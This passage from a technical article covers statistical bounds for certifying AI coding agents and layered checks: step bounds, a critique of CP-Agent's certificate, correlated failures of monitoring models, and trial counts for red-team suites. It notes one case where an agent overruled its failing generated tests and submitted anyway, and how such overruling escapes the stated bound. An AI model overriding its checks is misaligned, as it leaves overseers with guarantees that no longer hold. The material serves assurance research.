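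When there are no failures, the direct bound is about ln(1/δ)/n. Combining T steps gives about T · ln(T/δ)/n. The logarithm grows slightly because the steps share δ, but most of the increase comes from adding T bounds together. Candidate controllers only share δ. The developer will release one of them, so nobody adds their bounds. For 300 clean runs and δ = 0.05, the two costs compare as follows:

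| Number | Combined bound for that many steps | Direct bound for each of that many controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 32.9% | 2.0% |

The gap is wider when runs stop early. In the earlier example, where 300, 100 and 20 runs were active at the three steps, the combined bound was 22.8%, or 20.5% with the best division of δ. If those counts come from the same 300 clean runs, the direct bound is still 1.0%.

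With a few failures, the combined bound is still larger than the direct one, but by a smaller factor. If each of the five steps has one false admission and the other runs stay active to the end, the direct bound is 3.5% and the combined bound is about 11%.

### When to use step bounds

A direct bound needs complete runs. If one team has tested a search tool and another has tested the language model that reads its results, there may be no complete runs to count, in which case the developer has to combine the findings from the separate tests.

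Step bounds also have uses that a whole-run bound doesn't. With them, a user can judge how far to trust a program that the agent admitted at its third step, and a developer can set a stricter admission rule at one step than at another. They also help to locate a fault. If 10 of 300 runs end in a false admission, a developer looking for the cause needs to know whether all 10 happened at step 1.

A developer can choose the step limit without using step bounds. For each limit from 1 to 5, the developer can count the runs with a false admission by that step and compute a direct bound at level δ/5. If none of 300 runs has a false admission, all five bounds are 1.5%. The developer can pick any limit after seeing the bounds, provided the agent behaves the same way under every limit.

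A developer can also report both kinds of bound if it splits δ between them. Giving 0.03 of the 0.05 to the direct bound and the rest to the step bounds raises the direct bound only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

### CP-Agent's certificate

Wang and colleagues combine step bounds. Their certificate is a lower bound on the chance that a run ends in a clean success within T steps. For the runs that are active at step t, let q(t) be the rate of false admission and h(t) the rate of clean success. U(t) is the upper bound on q(t) and L(t) the lower bound on h(t). If all these bounds hold, the proof has three steps:

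1. The chance of no false admission in the whole run is at least the product of the (1 − U(t)). Runs that have already succeeded can't have a false admission later, so including them only lowers the rate.
2. The chance that a run is still active after step T is at most the product of the (1 − L(t)), because a run that stays active has not succeeded at any step.
3. A run without a false admission has either succeeded or is still active. Subtracting the second product from the first therefore gives a lower bound on the chance of clean success:

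C = (1 − U(1)) · … · (1 − U(T)) − (1 − L(1)) · … · (1 − L(T))

If the result is negative, the certificate is 0. The proof doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each rate is conditional on the run having reached that step.

Wang and colleagues report these values for T = 5, computed from their 166 calibration problems:

| Controller | Product of (1 − U) | Product of (1 − L) | Certificate |
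|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Language model alone | 63.9% | 60.3% | 3.6% |
| 2. With validator | 69.5% | 63.4% | 6.1% |
| 3. With prober | 73.4% | 61.9% | 11.5% |
| 4. With generated tests | 76.5% | 60.3% | 16.2% |
| 5. With memory | 79.5% | 54.1% | 25.4% |

They select the fifth controller because it has the highest certificate. The bounds for all five controllers hold jointly, so the 25.4% remains valid after this selection.

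They also point out that each certificate is below the share of ICPC-Eval problems that the same controller solves (33.9% for the fifth controller). This is weak support, because ICPC-Eval contains different problems and counts successes that follow a wrong submission.

A direct bound might have been much higher than 25.4%. The agent with memory solved 100 of the 166 calibration problems with its first submission. If 100 runs ended in a clean success under the full admission rule, the direct lower bound would be about 52%, even after dividing δ = 0.10 among the five controllers.

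### What the reported values imply

Wang and colleagues do not report how many active runs, false admissions and clean successes there were at each step, so readers can't recompute the certificates. The reported products still limit what those counts could have been.

For the controller with memory, the product of the factors (1 − L(t)) is 54.1%. No factor can be smaller than the whole product, so L(1) is at most about 45.9%. With 166 runs and a level of 0.0005, at most 97 runs therefore ended in a clean success at the first step.

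The other product, reported as 79.5% for this controller, is harder to explain. If all 166 runs were active at every step and none had a false admission, each upper bound U(t) would be 4.5% and the product of the five (1 − U(t)) terms would be 79.5%, the highest value that the counts of false admissions alone can give. Almost every run would have to remain active until the fifth step to reach that value, but the agent's first submission was often correct, so many runs should have stopped much earlier. If 97 had succeeded at step 1, for instance, the product could be no higher than 61.5%.

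Wang and colleagues' second upper bound, which is based on how well the checks perform, may explain the 79.5%, but the paper doesn't give the step counts used for that bound either.

The first row doesn't fit the rule that the language model alone admits its first program. Under that rule, every run should end at step 1, in either a false admission or a clean success. One minus the upper bound on false admissions would then almost equal the lower bound on clean successes, and the two products for that step should add up to about 100%. The reported values add up to 124.2%. If T = 5, the four later steps have no runs, which makes the first product, and therefore the certificate, zero. Wang and colleagues may have let this controller make several attempts during calibration. Until they publish the counts, the five certificates are better evidence for the ranking of the controllers than for the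 exact percentages.

### A tighter way to combine the same bounds

The certificate is looser than necessary even when T = 1, where it reduces to L − U although L alone is a valid lower bound on the chance of clean success. It gets looser with more steps because the first product is computed as if every run stayed at risk of a false admission until step T.

Working backwards from the last step avoids this. The calculation below is not in Wang and colleagues' paper, but it needs only the bounds they already have. Let v(t) be the chance that a run active at step t goes on to a clean success. Such a run succeeds at once with probability h(t), and stays active with probability 1 − q(t) − h(t), so

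v(t) = h(t) + (1 − q(t) − h(t)) · v(t + 1)

with v(T + 1) = 0. Because v(t + 1) is at most 1, the right-hand side rises as h(t) rises and falls as q(t) rises. Its lowest possible value therefore has h(t) = L(t) and q(t) = U(t). If those two add up to more than 1, v(t) is still at least L(t). In both cases, v(t) is at least

V(t) = L(t) + max(0, 1 − U(t) − L(t)) · V(t + 1)

with V(T + 1) = 0. V(1) is the lower bound for the whole run.

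Suppose (U, L) is (0.04, 0.50) at step 1 and (0.10, 0.30) at step 2, and step 3 is an empty cell, which has U = 1 and L = 0. Wang and colleagues' formula gives

0.96 × 0.90 × 0 − 0.50 × 0.70 × 1 = −0.35

so their certificate is 0. The recursion gives V(3) = 0, V(2) = 0.30 and

V(1) = 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.30 = 0.638

or 63.8%. The empty step adds nothing to this bound, but it also can't cancel the successes at the first two steps. Even if the developer drops the third step, the product formula gives only 51.4%. In code:

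```python
def run_success_bound(U, L):
    v = 0.0
    for u, l in zip(reversed(U), reversed(L)):
        v = l + max(0.0, 1 - u - l) * v
    return v

run_success_bound([0.04, 0.10, 1], [0.50, 0.30, 0])   # 0.638
```

The recursion never gives a lower value than the product formula. To see this, let P and Q be the products of the (1 − U) and the (1 − L) over the steps after t. If the recursion is at least P − Q from step t + 1 onwards, then including step t puts it ahead by at least L(t) · (1 − P) + U(t) · Q, which can't be negative. (If U(t) + L(t) is more than 1, the product formula gives at most 1 − U(t), which is less than L(t).)

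The same argument gives an upper bound W(t) on the chance that a run active at step t ends in a false admission. As long as U(t) + L(t) is at most 1,

W(t) = U(t) + (1 − U(t) − L(t)) · W(t + 1)

with W(T + 1) = 0. If the sum is more than 1, W(t) = 1 − L(t). In the example with the empty third step, W(1) is 36.2%, whereas multiplying the (1 − U) would give an upper bound of 100%.

This helps most when many runs succeed early. In the example with 300, 100 and 20 active runs, suppose that the 200 runs that stopped at step 1 and the 80 that stopped at step 2 were all clean successes. With δ = 0.05 shared among three upper and three lower bounds, W(1) is about 5.6%, compared with 22.8% for the product. The lower bounds on success show that few runs reach the third step, so its loose upper bound has little effect. The direct bound of 1.0% is still much tighter.

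### Parts tested separately

A developer who has only separate tests of each part can avoid adding the worst cases by using a method that the statistician Robert Buehler published in 1957. The method applies to the product of two binomial rates, which is the success rate of a system that works only if both its parts work.

*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example of a two-part system with 6 successful tests of one part and 8 of the other. Multiplying the 95% lower bounds for each part gives a 90% lower bound on the system's reliability of 60.7% × 68.8%, or 41.7%. Buehler's method gives 68.1% at the same confidence level.

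Buehler's method inverts a single test for the whole system. The developer ranks all possible outcomes, for instance by the product of the two observed success rates. For every pair of possible true success rates, they calculate the chance of an outcome ranked at least as high as the one observed, and reject the pair if this chance is 10% or less. The bound is the lowest system success rate among the remaining pairs.

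No outcome ranks higher than 14 successes in 14 tests, so the chance of a result at least this good is r₁⁶ · r₂⁸, where r₁ and r₂ are the parts' true success rates. For a given system success rate R = r₁ · r₂, this chance is highest when the part with more tests never fails (r₂ = 1), and it then equals R⁶. Setting R⁶ = 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.1^(1/6), or 68.1%, the same as 6 successful tests of the complete system would give. Li shows that for any number of parts with perfect records, the smallest sample determines the bound.

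For five steps, each tested 300 times without a failure, and δ = 0.05, Buehler's method bounds the system's failure rate at 1.0%, the same as the direct test, while combining separately computed step bounds gives 7.4%. Most of the looseness in the combined bound comes from computing the step bounds separately.

The method also works when some tests fail. If the first part succeeds in 4 of 6 tests and the second in 7 of 8, the lower bound on the overall success rate is 31.5%, compared with 14.4% from multiplying separate bounds. But the method gives no bound for the individual parts, and the developer has to fix the ranking before seeing the results. The separate tests must also represent the conditions in which the parts work together. For example, a model that summarizes search results needs testing on results like those its search tool returns.

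Unless every test succeeds, the bound usually requires a computer search over all combinations of true rates, and an incomplete search makes the system look too reliable. In the 14-success example, a search that stopped at a success rate of 85% for each part would report a bound of 72.25%. If the true rates are 80% and 90%, the system works 72% of the time, so that bound is false. This outcome has an 11.3% chance, more than the 10% the method allows. Li's algorithm divides the possible rates into boxes and discards a box only after proving it can't lower the bound, so a developer can stop the search early and still report a valid number. Li has tried it on systems with one or two parts and names larger systems as the main unsolved problem.

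### Dividing the risk budget

So far we have divided δ. A developer may also want to divide the risk budget α by deciding how much of the tolerated failure rate each step may use. Whether these shares must add up to α depends on the denominator of the rate.

Rates per active run add up. If a(t) is the chance that a run reaches step t, the chance of a false admission somewhere in the run is

a(1) · q(1) + … + a(T) · q(T)

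which is at most q(1) + … + q(T). To keep the whole run within α, it is enough for the limits on the separate steps to add up to α. A limit of α at every step isn't enough. If a run has a 10% chance of a false admission at each of five steps and otherwise always continues, 41% of runs will end in one.

Rates per admission don't add up when the agent stops at its first admission. Let g(t) be the chance that a run admits a program at step t, and r(t) the share of those programs that are wrong. If every r(t) is at most α, then

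g(1) · r(1) + … + g(T) · r(T) ≤ α · (g(1) + … + g(T)) ≤ α

because a run admits at most one program, so the g(t) add up to at most 1. CP-Agent's limit of 10% at each step is of this kind. If the agent meets it at every step, at most 10% of its runs end in a false admission, rather than 50%. An agent that could keep submitting programs after a wrong one would lose this protection.

But 166 calibration runs are too few to show that CP-Agent meets the limit at all five steps. Each step would need at least 66 admitted programs without an error, and 166 runs can supply that many at two steps at most. Under Wang and colleagues' threshold rule, the agent would have to stop admitting programs at the other steps. With the same 0.025 share of δ divided among the five controllers, a single bound on the share of wrong programs among all those a controller admits, at any step, would need only 51 admitted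 programs without an error.

Dividing α also requires many more trials when the rates are per active run. Suppose a developer will tolerate false admissions in 5% of runs, with δ = 0.05, and allows 1% at each of five steps. Splitting δ equally gives each step a level of 0.01, so each needs 459 active runs without a false admission. The direct test needs 59 runs in total. If only one run in ten reached step 5, the developer would need about 4,590 runs to get 459 there.

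Testing single steps doesn't reduce the number of correct moves needed for long tasks either. For the Towers of Hanoi task with about a million moves, a 5% limit on the failure rate of the whole run allows an average error rate of 5 in 100 million per move. Showing that the model meets this per-move rate at 95% confidence takes about 60 million correct answers on randomly chosen moves. Testing whole runs takes 59 runs without an error, or about 59 million moves. Single moves are easier to run in parallel, though.

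Unlike the shares of δ, the shares of α don't have to be fixed before calibration. If the step bounds hold jointly, their sum bounds the risk for the whole run, regardless of how much each step contributes. In the example with 300, 100 and 20 clean runs, the three bounds at equal levels are 1.4%, 4.0% and 18.5%. They add up to 23.9%, so the system meets a limit of 25%. A developer who had limited each step to a third of the 25% would have rejected the system because of step 3.

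### Uneven shares in control engineering

Engineers who plan the movements of robots and vehicles do have to divide α in advance, because the division affects the plan. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of breaking any constraint during a planned movement. Engineers use the union bound to split it into a separate limit for each constraint at each time step.

Ono and Williams (2008), in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, proposed choosing these limits to get the best plan. Their example is a race car, which can take a corner faster by following a riskier path. The upper stage of their method divides the risk among the time steps, and the lower stage finds the best sequence of controls for that division. The method then repeats both stages, moving risk from time steps that don't use their share to those that could do better with more. They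 tested it on depth planning for an underwater vehicle, where it was faster than earlier methods and gave better plans.

The gain from dividing the risk unevenly is easy to calculate for a car whose distance from the wall has a normally distributed error. If 10 time steps share a 5% risk of hitting the wall equally, each gets 0.5%, and the car has to plan to stay 2.58 standard deviations away. If a single step at the corner gets 4% and the other nine split the remaining 1% equally, the total risk is still at most 5%. The car then has to stay only 1.75 standard deviations away at the corner, but about 3.06 at the other steps. Where the track is wide and straight, the larger distance doesn't make the car's plan any worse.

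*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares dividing a risk budget to allocating a limited resource. Equal shares leave much of the budget unused. In an example from *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the true risk under an equal division was much lower than the planned risk, and optimizing the division brought the two close together. Equal shares are still common because they are simpler to compute. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses them for one part of its risk budget, which adds some extra caution but makes the optimization problem easier.

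An agent's developer can make a similar trade with admission rules. If the agent solves most problems at step 1, a looser rule there and a stricter one at later steps may admit more correct programs for the same total risk. These engineers usually calculate each risk from a model of the disturbances, but the developer has to estimate it from runs. The bounds therefore have to hold jointly for every combination of rules the developer might choose.

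### Equal shares in conformal motion planning

Some motion planners estimate the size of their prediction errors from data instead of assuming a model. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, plan a path for a robot or car among pedestrians whose movements a neural network predicts. For each future time step, they compare the predictions with K recorded trajectories held out of training, and sort the errors by size. They draw a circle around each predicted position, with a radius equal to one of the largest recorded errors, and keep the vehicle out of it. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how people move, except that the vehicle doesn't influence them.

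To cover T time steps with a total failure probability of δ, they give each step δ/T. The radius for a step is the error with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up, when the errors from the K recorded trajectories are sorted from smallest to largest. If this rank is greater than K, no recorded error is large enough and the circle is infinite. A finite circle requires K to be at least T/δ − 1. With δ = 0.05, a single step needs 19 recorded trajectories and 20 steps need 399, so the minimum grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

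Their δ is the chance that a new trajectory leaves at least one circle, averaged over the possible calibration sets. This makes it closer to the overall 19% in the first section, which combined the α and δ budgets, than to either budget alone. A particular calibration set may give a higher failure rate.

As with agents, scoring the whole run once would avoid dividing δ. Lindemann and colleagues suggest recording only the largest prediction error among several pedestrians at the same time step. Taking the largest error over all the time steps as well would reduce the minimum number of trajectories from 399 to 19. Errors grow with the length of the forecast, so the planner would first have to scale them, using data from outside the calibration set. Otherwise the large errors at the end would also determine the size of the circles at the beginning. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning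 with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) still divides δ equally among the steps in the forecast.

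## Combining checks without assuming that they fail independently

Suppose a developer runs two checks on every output, and each check misses 10% of the bad ones. If the misses are independent, 1% of bad outputs pass both checks. If both checks miss the same outputs, 10% pass both. The developer can't tell which is the case by testing each check separately.

### The limits on a joint probability

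If m events have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the probability that they all happen lies within the Fréchet-Hoeffding limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

The upper limit holds because the events can't all happen together more often than the rarest one happens. The lower limit is the union bound applied to the events not happening. Either limit can be the true value, so nobody can improve on them without information about how the events overlap.

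The rate at which both checks miss is between 0 and 10%. A safety claim has to use the upper limit, so testing several checks separately justifies only the lowest of their individual miss-rate bounds. Adding a second check with the same miss rate therefore doesn't improve the guarantee.

The lower limit matters for a pipeline in which every part has to work. If four parts each work 75% of the time, multiplying gives a 31.6% success rate for the pipeline, but the lower limit is 0 because a different part could fail each time, with exactly one failure in every run.

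### How often two models fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how much failures overlap when two agents use the same language model. In each of 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction, one agent handed its work to a second, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized model. The second used another copy of that model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B) or a model from a different vendor (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 missions for each.

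With two copies of one model, the first agent failed in 39.4% of missions and the second in 37.2%. Both failed in 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the 2,418 missions in which at least one agent failed, both failed in 2,177 (90.0%).

| Second agent | Fails overall | Both fail, where either fails | Fails after the first has failed | Odds ratio |
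|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 784 |
| Same vendor, different model | 50.8% | 73.6% | 97.2% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 36.9% | 79.4% | 87.3% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so it would be 1 if the failures were independent. Changing the model cut it by a factor of six or seven, and Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a clear drop in two other arrangements of agents. They had predicted a further drop from changing the vendor, but the difference between 131 and 107 is within sampling error, and the other arrangements showed no consistent effect. The experiment used only one alternative model from the same vendor and one from another, so it can't show whether vendors matter in general.

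For someone choosing a second check, the fourth column is more relevant than the odds ratio. The smaller model's failures were less closely tied to the first agent's, but it failed so often that it also failed in 97.2% of the missions where the first agent had failed, a higher rate than for a second copy of the first agent's model.

The agents were doing tasks, not judging each other's work, so these percentages are not miss rates for checks. The handoff may also cause some of the overlap, since a bad output from the first agent makes the second one's task harder. But it can't explain all of it, because in one of the other arrangements two copies worked without seeing each other's output and still failed together in 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed.

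The failures also overlapped heavily when the first agent was much stronger. Grok 4.5 failed in 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent, Mistral Small, failed in all 33. The observed joint failure rate therefore equaled the better agent's failure rate, which is the highest it could be.

The danger of such overlap depends on the design. With two copies of Mistral Small, multiplying the success rates predicts that both agents succeed in 38% of missions, but both succeeded in 60%. The independence assumption was therefore too pessimistic for a pipeline that needs both agents to succeed, and far too optimistic for a design that relies on one agent to succeed when the other fails.

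### A product that needs no independence

A developer can still multiply if the second rate is measured on the right outputs:

P(bad output passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

This is true however the checks are related. The developer runs the second check only on bad outputs that the first one missed. If the two checks miss the same bad outputs, all of these outputs pass the second check too, and the product stays at 10%. If the checks are independent, one in ten passes, and the product is 1%.

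Each factor gets its own exact upper bound and its own share of δ. Adding a third check would require testing it on bad outputs that had passed the first two, and these soon run out.

Suppose the developer has 300 bad outputs, of which 30 pass the first check and 1 of those passes the second. With δ = 0.05, there are two ways to bound the chance that a bad output passes both:

| Method | Calculation | Bound |
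|---|---|---|
| Count the joint survivors | U(1, 300, 0.05) | 1.6% |
| Multiply the two factors | U(30, 300, 0.025) × U(1, 30, 0.025) = 14.0% × 17.2% | 2.4% |

The product is higher for the same reason that combined step bounds were higher than a direct bound on the whole run. When every bad output has gone through both checks, counting the ones that both missed is simpler and usually gives a lower bound.

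The product is useful when there is extra data on the second check. A company might have kept 300 bad outputs that got past its first check, without recording how many that check had stopped. If 10 of the 300 pass the second check, the second factor falls to about 6.0%. The first factor is still 14.0% from the original test, so the product is 0.8%, half the direct bound. The stored outputs must be representative of all the bad outputs that pass the first check, and they may not be if the company found only the obvious ones.

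### The two factors in CP-Agent

Wang and colleagues compute a second upper bound on false admissions as a product of this kind. The first factor covers wrong programs that get past the prober, and the second covers the share of those that also pass the generated tests. At each step they use the lower of this product and the "raw" bound, which comes from counting false admissions directly.

If both factors come from the same runs as the raw bound, the product is rarely lower than the raw bound. Suppose 60 of 166 active runs produce a wrong program that gets past the prober, and none of these programs passes the tests. At the levels Wang and colleagues assign, the raw bound is 4.5% and the product is 5.3%.

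The product is also valid only if the agent never admits a program that has failed a check. Wang and colleagues state this condition and add that only the raw bound is valid without it. Their pseudocode enforces the condition, but one of their examples seems to break it. On a problem from the contest site Codeforces, a correct program failed several generated tests. The agent looked for a real counterexample, found none, kept the program and submitted it successfully.

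Overruling the tests was right in that case, but an agent that can overrule a check may also do so for a wrong program. The product would not include that false admission, because it covers only programs that pass. One remedy is to count an overruled check as passed, both in calibration and in use.

Enforcing every check has a drawback, because the generated tests also rejected 19 of 66 correct programs in a separate trial. Wang and colleagues reran the agent on those 19 cases with and without the tests. It solved the same 14 both times, so the false alarms did not prevent any solutions. With the tests, though, the agent needed an average of 5.6 extra actions to recover in those 14 cases.

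### Recomputing the value of the generated tests

Wang and colleagues express the second factor as an amount of evidence in nats, which is minus its natural logarithm. One nat means that at most 36.8% of the wrong programs pass, and two nats mean at most 13.5%. They report 1.00 nats for the generated tests.

The published counts give a smaller figure. In the trial described earlier, 11 of 51 wrong programs passed the whole suite. At the stated level of 0.001, the exact upper bound is

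U(11, 51, 0.001) = 43.3%

which is 0.84 nats. Replacing 36.8% with 43.3% would raise the product by about 18%.

Different counts could explain the discrepancy. If 8 of 51 programs had passed, the evidence would be 1.01 nats, and a sample twice as large with the original survival rate would give about the same. A different level could also explain it, but 11 of 51 gives 1.00 nats only at a level of about 0.015, which matches none of the shares in the paper. Next to the 1.00 nats, Wang and colleagues quote "11/58 = 19.0%", which is the share of surviving programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that survive. Using those counts by mistake would give 0.95 nats.

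The 51 programs are also the wrong sample for this factor. A different language model wrote them, and they had been screened by the public tests but not by CP-Agent's prober. If the prober tends to catch the same mistakes as the generated tests, the wrong programs it lets through will be harder for those tests to catch, and the survival rate would be higher than 11 in 51. Estimating the factor requires wrong programs from the calibrated agent itself, collected after the prober, with verdicts on those that the tests rejected.

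The paper is also inconsistent about how evidence adds up. The main text adds the evidence from every step so far, which would give 5 nats by step 5 and a factor of 0.7%. The appendix corrects this by adding only evidence from checks on the same program, because testing the first program doesn't help estimate how often a wrong fifth program passes. According to the appendix, CP-Agent uses only the current step's tests.

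Suppose that at each of five steps the first factor is 50% and the tests provide 1 nat of evidence. With the correct rule, the product of the (1 − U) terms in the certificate is 36%. Adding evidence across steps would raise it to 73%. If the calculation followed the main text, this error could make the reported certificates too high for the two controllers with generated tests, but it can't explain the high values for the other three.

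### Bounds from partial overlaps

Sometimes there are data on some combinations of a system's parts, but nobody has run all the parts together. Suppose three parts each succeed in 60% of runs, and any two of them succeed together in 46.5%. The runs where the first and second parts both succeed, and the runs where the first and third both succeed, all fall within the 60% where the first part succeeds. These two groups must therefore overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0% of runs, so all three parts succeed at least that often. The Fréchet-Hoeffding lower limit, which uses only the three separate rates, is 0.

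Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this reasoning to more parts and to rates estimated from samples. They use linear programming, a standard method for finding the lowest or highest value of a sum under linear constraints:

1. List every joint outcome. Four parts that can each succeed or fail have 2⁴ = 16 outcomes, whose unknown probabilities add up to 1.
2. For each part, and each group of parts with data, compute exact lower and upper bounds on how often they all succeed. The probabilities of the matching outcomes must add up to a figure between these bounds.
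3. Among all the sets of probabilities that meet these constraints, find the one with the lowest chance that every part succeeds.

If all the exact bounds hold, the true probabilities meet the constraints, so the lowest value the constraints allow can't be above the true success rate. By the union bound, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This is true however the parts depend on each other.

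In Python, with the exact bounds as input:

```python
from itertools import product
from scipy.optimize import linprog

def all_succeed_floor(m, limits):
    cells = list(product([0, 1], repeat=m))
    A, b = [], []
    for group, (low, high) in limits.items():
        row = [float(all(c[i] for i in group)) for c in cells]
        A += [row, [-x for x in row]]
        b += [high, -low]
    goal = [float(all(c)) for c in cells]
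    return linprog(goal, A_ub=A, b_ub=b,
                   A_eq=[[1.0] * len(cells)], b_eq=[1.0]).fun

p, q = (0.6, 0.6), (0.465, 0.465)
all_succeed_floor(3, {(0,): p, (1,): p, (2,): p,
                      (0, 1): q, (0, 2): q, (1, 2): q})   # 0.33
```

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four copies of one model on 717 missions, with δ = 0.05. All four succeeded in 53.3% of the missions. The lower bound was 0.2455 when calculated from the four individual success rates and the six rates for pairs. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised it to 0.4116.

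Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error. Exact rates for individuals and pairs would have bounded the overall success rate between 50.8% and 55.7%. Adding exact rates for groups of three would have narrowed this to between 52.7% and 53.4%. But 14 two-sided intervals share δ, so each is wide.

In this experiment, all four copies had attempted the same missions, so their joint successes could be counted directly. All four succeeded in 382 of the 717 missions, which gives an exact lower bound of about 50.1%, nine percentage points above the linear program's bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count when the complete system has been run. The linear program is for systems that haven't been run as a whole, and it only suits a small number of parts, since 50 parts would have about 10¹⁵ joint outcomes.

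For checks, the developer enters miss rates instead of success rates and looks for the highest possible chance that every check misses. When misses are rare, the result is often the lowest joint miss rate in the data. If three checks each miss 10% of bad outputs and each pair misses 4% together, all three could miss the same 4%. Only a test of all three on the same bad outputs can show that the third check helps.

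### Why a fitted model can get worse with more data

Another way to estimate the missing overlaps is to fit a model of the dependence. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, in which each part has a hidden score and succeeds when that score passes a threshold. The scores are correlated through one shared factor, which might represent how easy a task is.

If three parts each succeed in 60% of runs, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%, the model implies that all three succeed in 39.2%. But the linear program showed that the true rate could be as low as 33.0% with the same individual and pair rates. An analyst who has only those rates can't tell the two cases apart and will estimate 39.2% in both.

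With a small sample, the lower confidence bound on this estimate may be below the true rate of 33.0%. As the sample grows, the bound rises towards 39.2%, because the margin for sampling error halves each time the sample quadruples while the model's error stays at 6.2 percentage points. With a large enough sample, the bound is almost always above the true rate.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated both cases, with 200 datasets of each size and a stated confidence of 95%. The table shows how often the model's lower bound was at or below the true rate:

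| Missions per dataset | True rate 39.2% (model correct) | True rate 33.0% (model wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The linear program's bound held in all 1,600 datasets. The second case is a deliberate worst case, and a real system may well be closer to the model. Data on all three parts together would reveal the error, but a developer with such data could count the successes directly and wouldn't need the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use the fitted model only as a diagnostic, never as a guarantee. A large gap between its bound and the linear program's suggests that more of the overlaps are worth measuring.

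## How many trials to plan for

So far the number of trials has been fixed and the bound has followed from the count. Before collecting any data, a developer can run the same calculation in reverse:

1. Choose α, the failure rate to tolerate in use.
2. List the bounds and divide δ among them as before, which gives each one its level η.
3. Find the smallest n at which an acceptable result would bring the bound down to α.

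### Plans that allow no failures

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1 − η^(1/n). This is at most α when (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ η. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln η / ln(1 − α)

For δ = 0.05 shared equally, each bound needs this many trials without a failure:

| Tolerated rate α | 1 bound (η = 0.05) | 5 bounds (η = 0.01) | 50 bounds (η = 0.001) |
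|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Fifty bounds need a little over twice as many trials each as a single bound, because the number of trials grows only logarithmically as each bound's share of δ shrinks. Lowering α adds many more trials, since a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared these requirements with eight public test suites for language models, of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If the model produces no harmful output, seven of the eight are large enough to support a 1% limit at 95% confidence, but none is large enough to support a 0.1% limit. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of producing none on a suite of 520 prompts, and a 12% chance on a suite of 2,100.

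### Plans that allow a few failures

The upper bound is at most α exactly when a system that fails at rate α would have k or fewer failures with probability at most η. For each number of allowed failures, the developer looks for the smallest n that meets this condition:

| Failures allowed | α = 5%, η = 0.05 | α = 5%, η = 0.001 | α = 1%, η = 0.05 | α = 1%, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 135 | 299 | 688 |
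| 1 | 93 | 181 | 473 | 920 |
| 2 | 124 | 220 | 628 | 1,119 |
| 5 | 208 | 324 | 1,049 | 1,640 |

GS and colleagues calculate the same kind of table for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. It starts at 45 trials with no failures and reaches 2,275 trials with 100 failures, an observed rate of 4.4%.

They also suggest adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. The exact bound doesn't cover this because it assumes n is fixed in advance. Suppose a developer certifies a system if it has no failures in 45 trials, at most one in 77, or at most two in 105, and adds trials only if the system hasn't yet passed. A system with a true failure rate just above 5% then passes about 18% of the time instead of 10%. The developer can prevent this by fixing the stopping points in advance and giving each one a share of η.

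A sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking, can save trials. In one comparison in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a sequential test needs about 63 trials on average, compared with 105 for a test of fixed size.

### The chance that a good system passes

A system can be well within the limit and still fail the test. With 299 trials and no failures allowed, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, because 0.999²⁹⁹ is 0.74. At a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it passes only 22% of the time. Larger tests that allow some failures give good systems a better chance. These are the chances of passing for α = 1% and η = 0.05:

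| Trials | Failures allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 57% |

Trial counts between these rows are poor choices. With 472 trials the test still allows no failures, so a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes only 62% of the time, less often than with 299 trials.

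Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, give the general formula. Let k* be the largest number of failures that still brings the bound down to α, which is the largest k with

P(X ≤ k) ≤ η when the failure rate is α

A system passes if it has k* or fewer failures. If its true failure rate is r, its chance of passing is therefore

P(X ≤ k*) when the failure rate is r

If even zero failures would be too many, the chance is 0. The function `prob_at_most` from the earlier code does the rest:

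```python
def allowed_failures(n, alpha, eta):
    k = -1
    while prob_at_most(k + 1, n, alpha) <= eta:
        k += 1
    return k

def pass_chance(n, r, alpha, eta):
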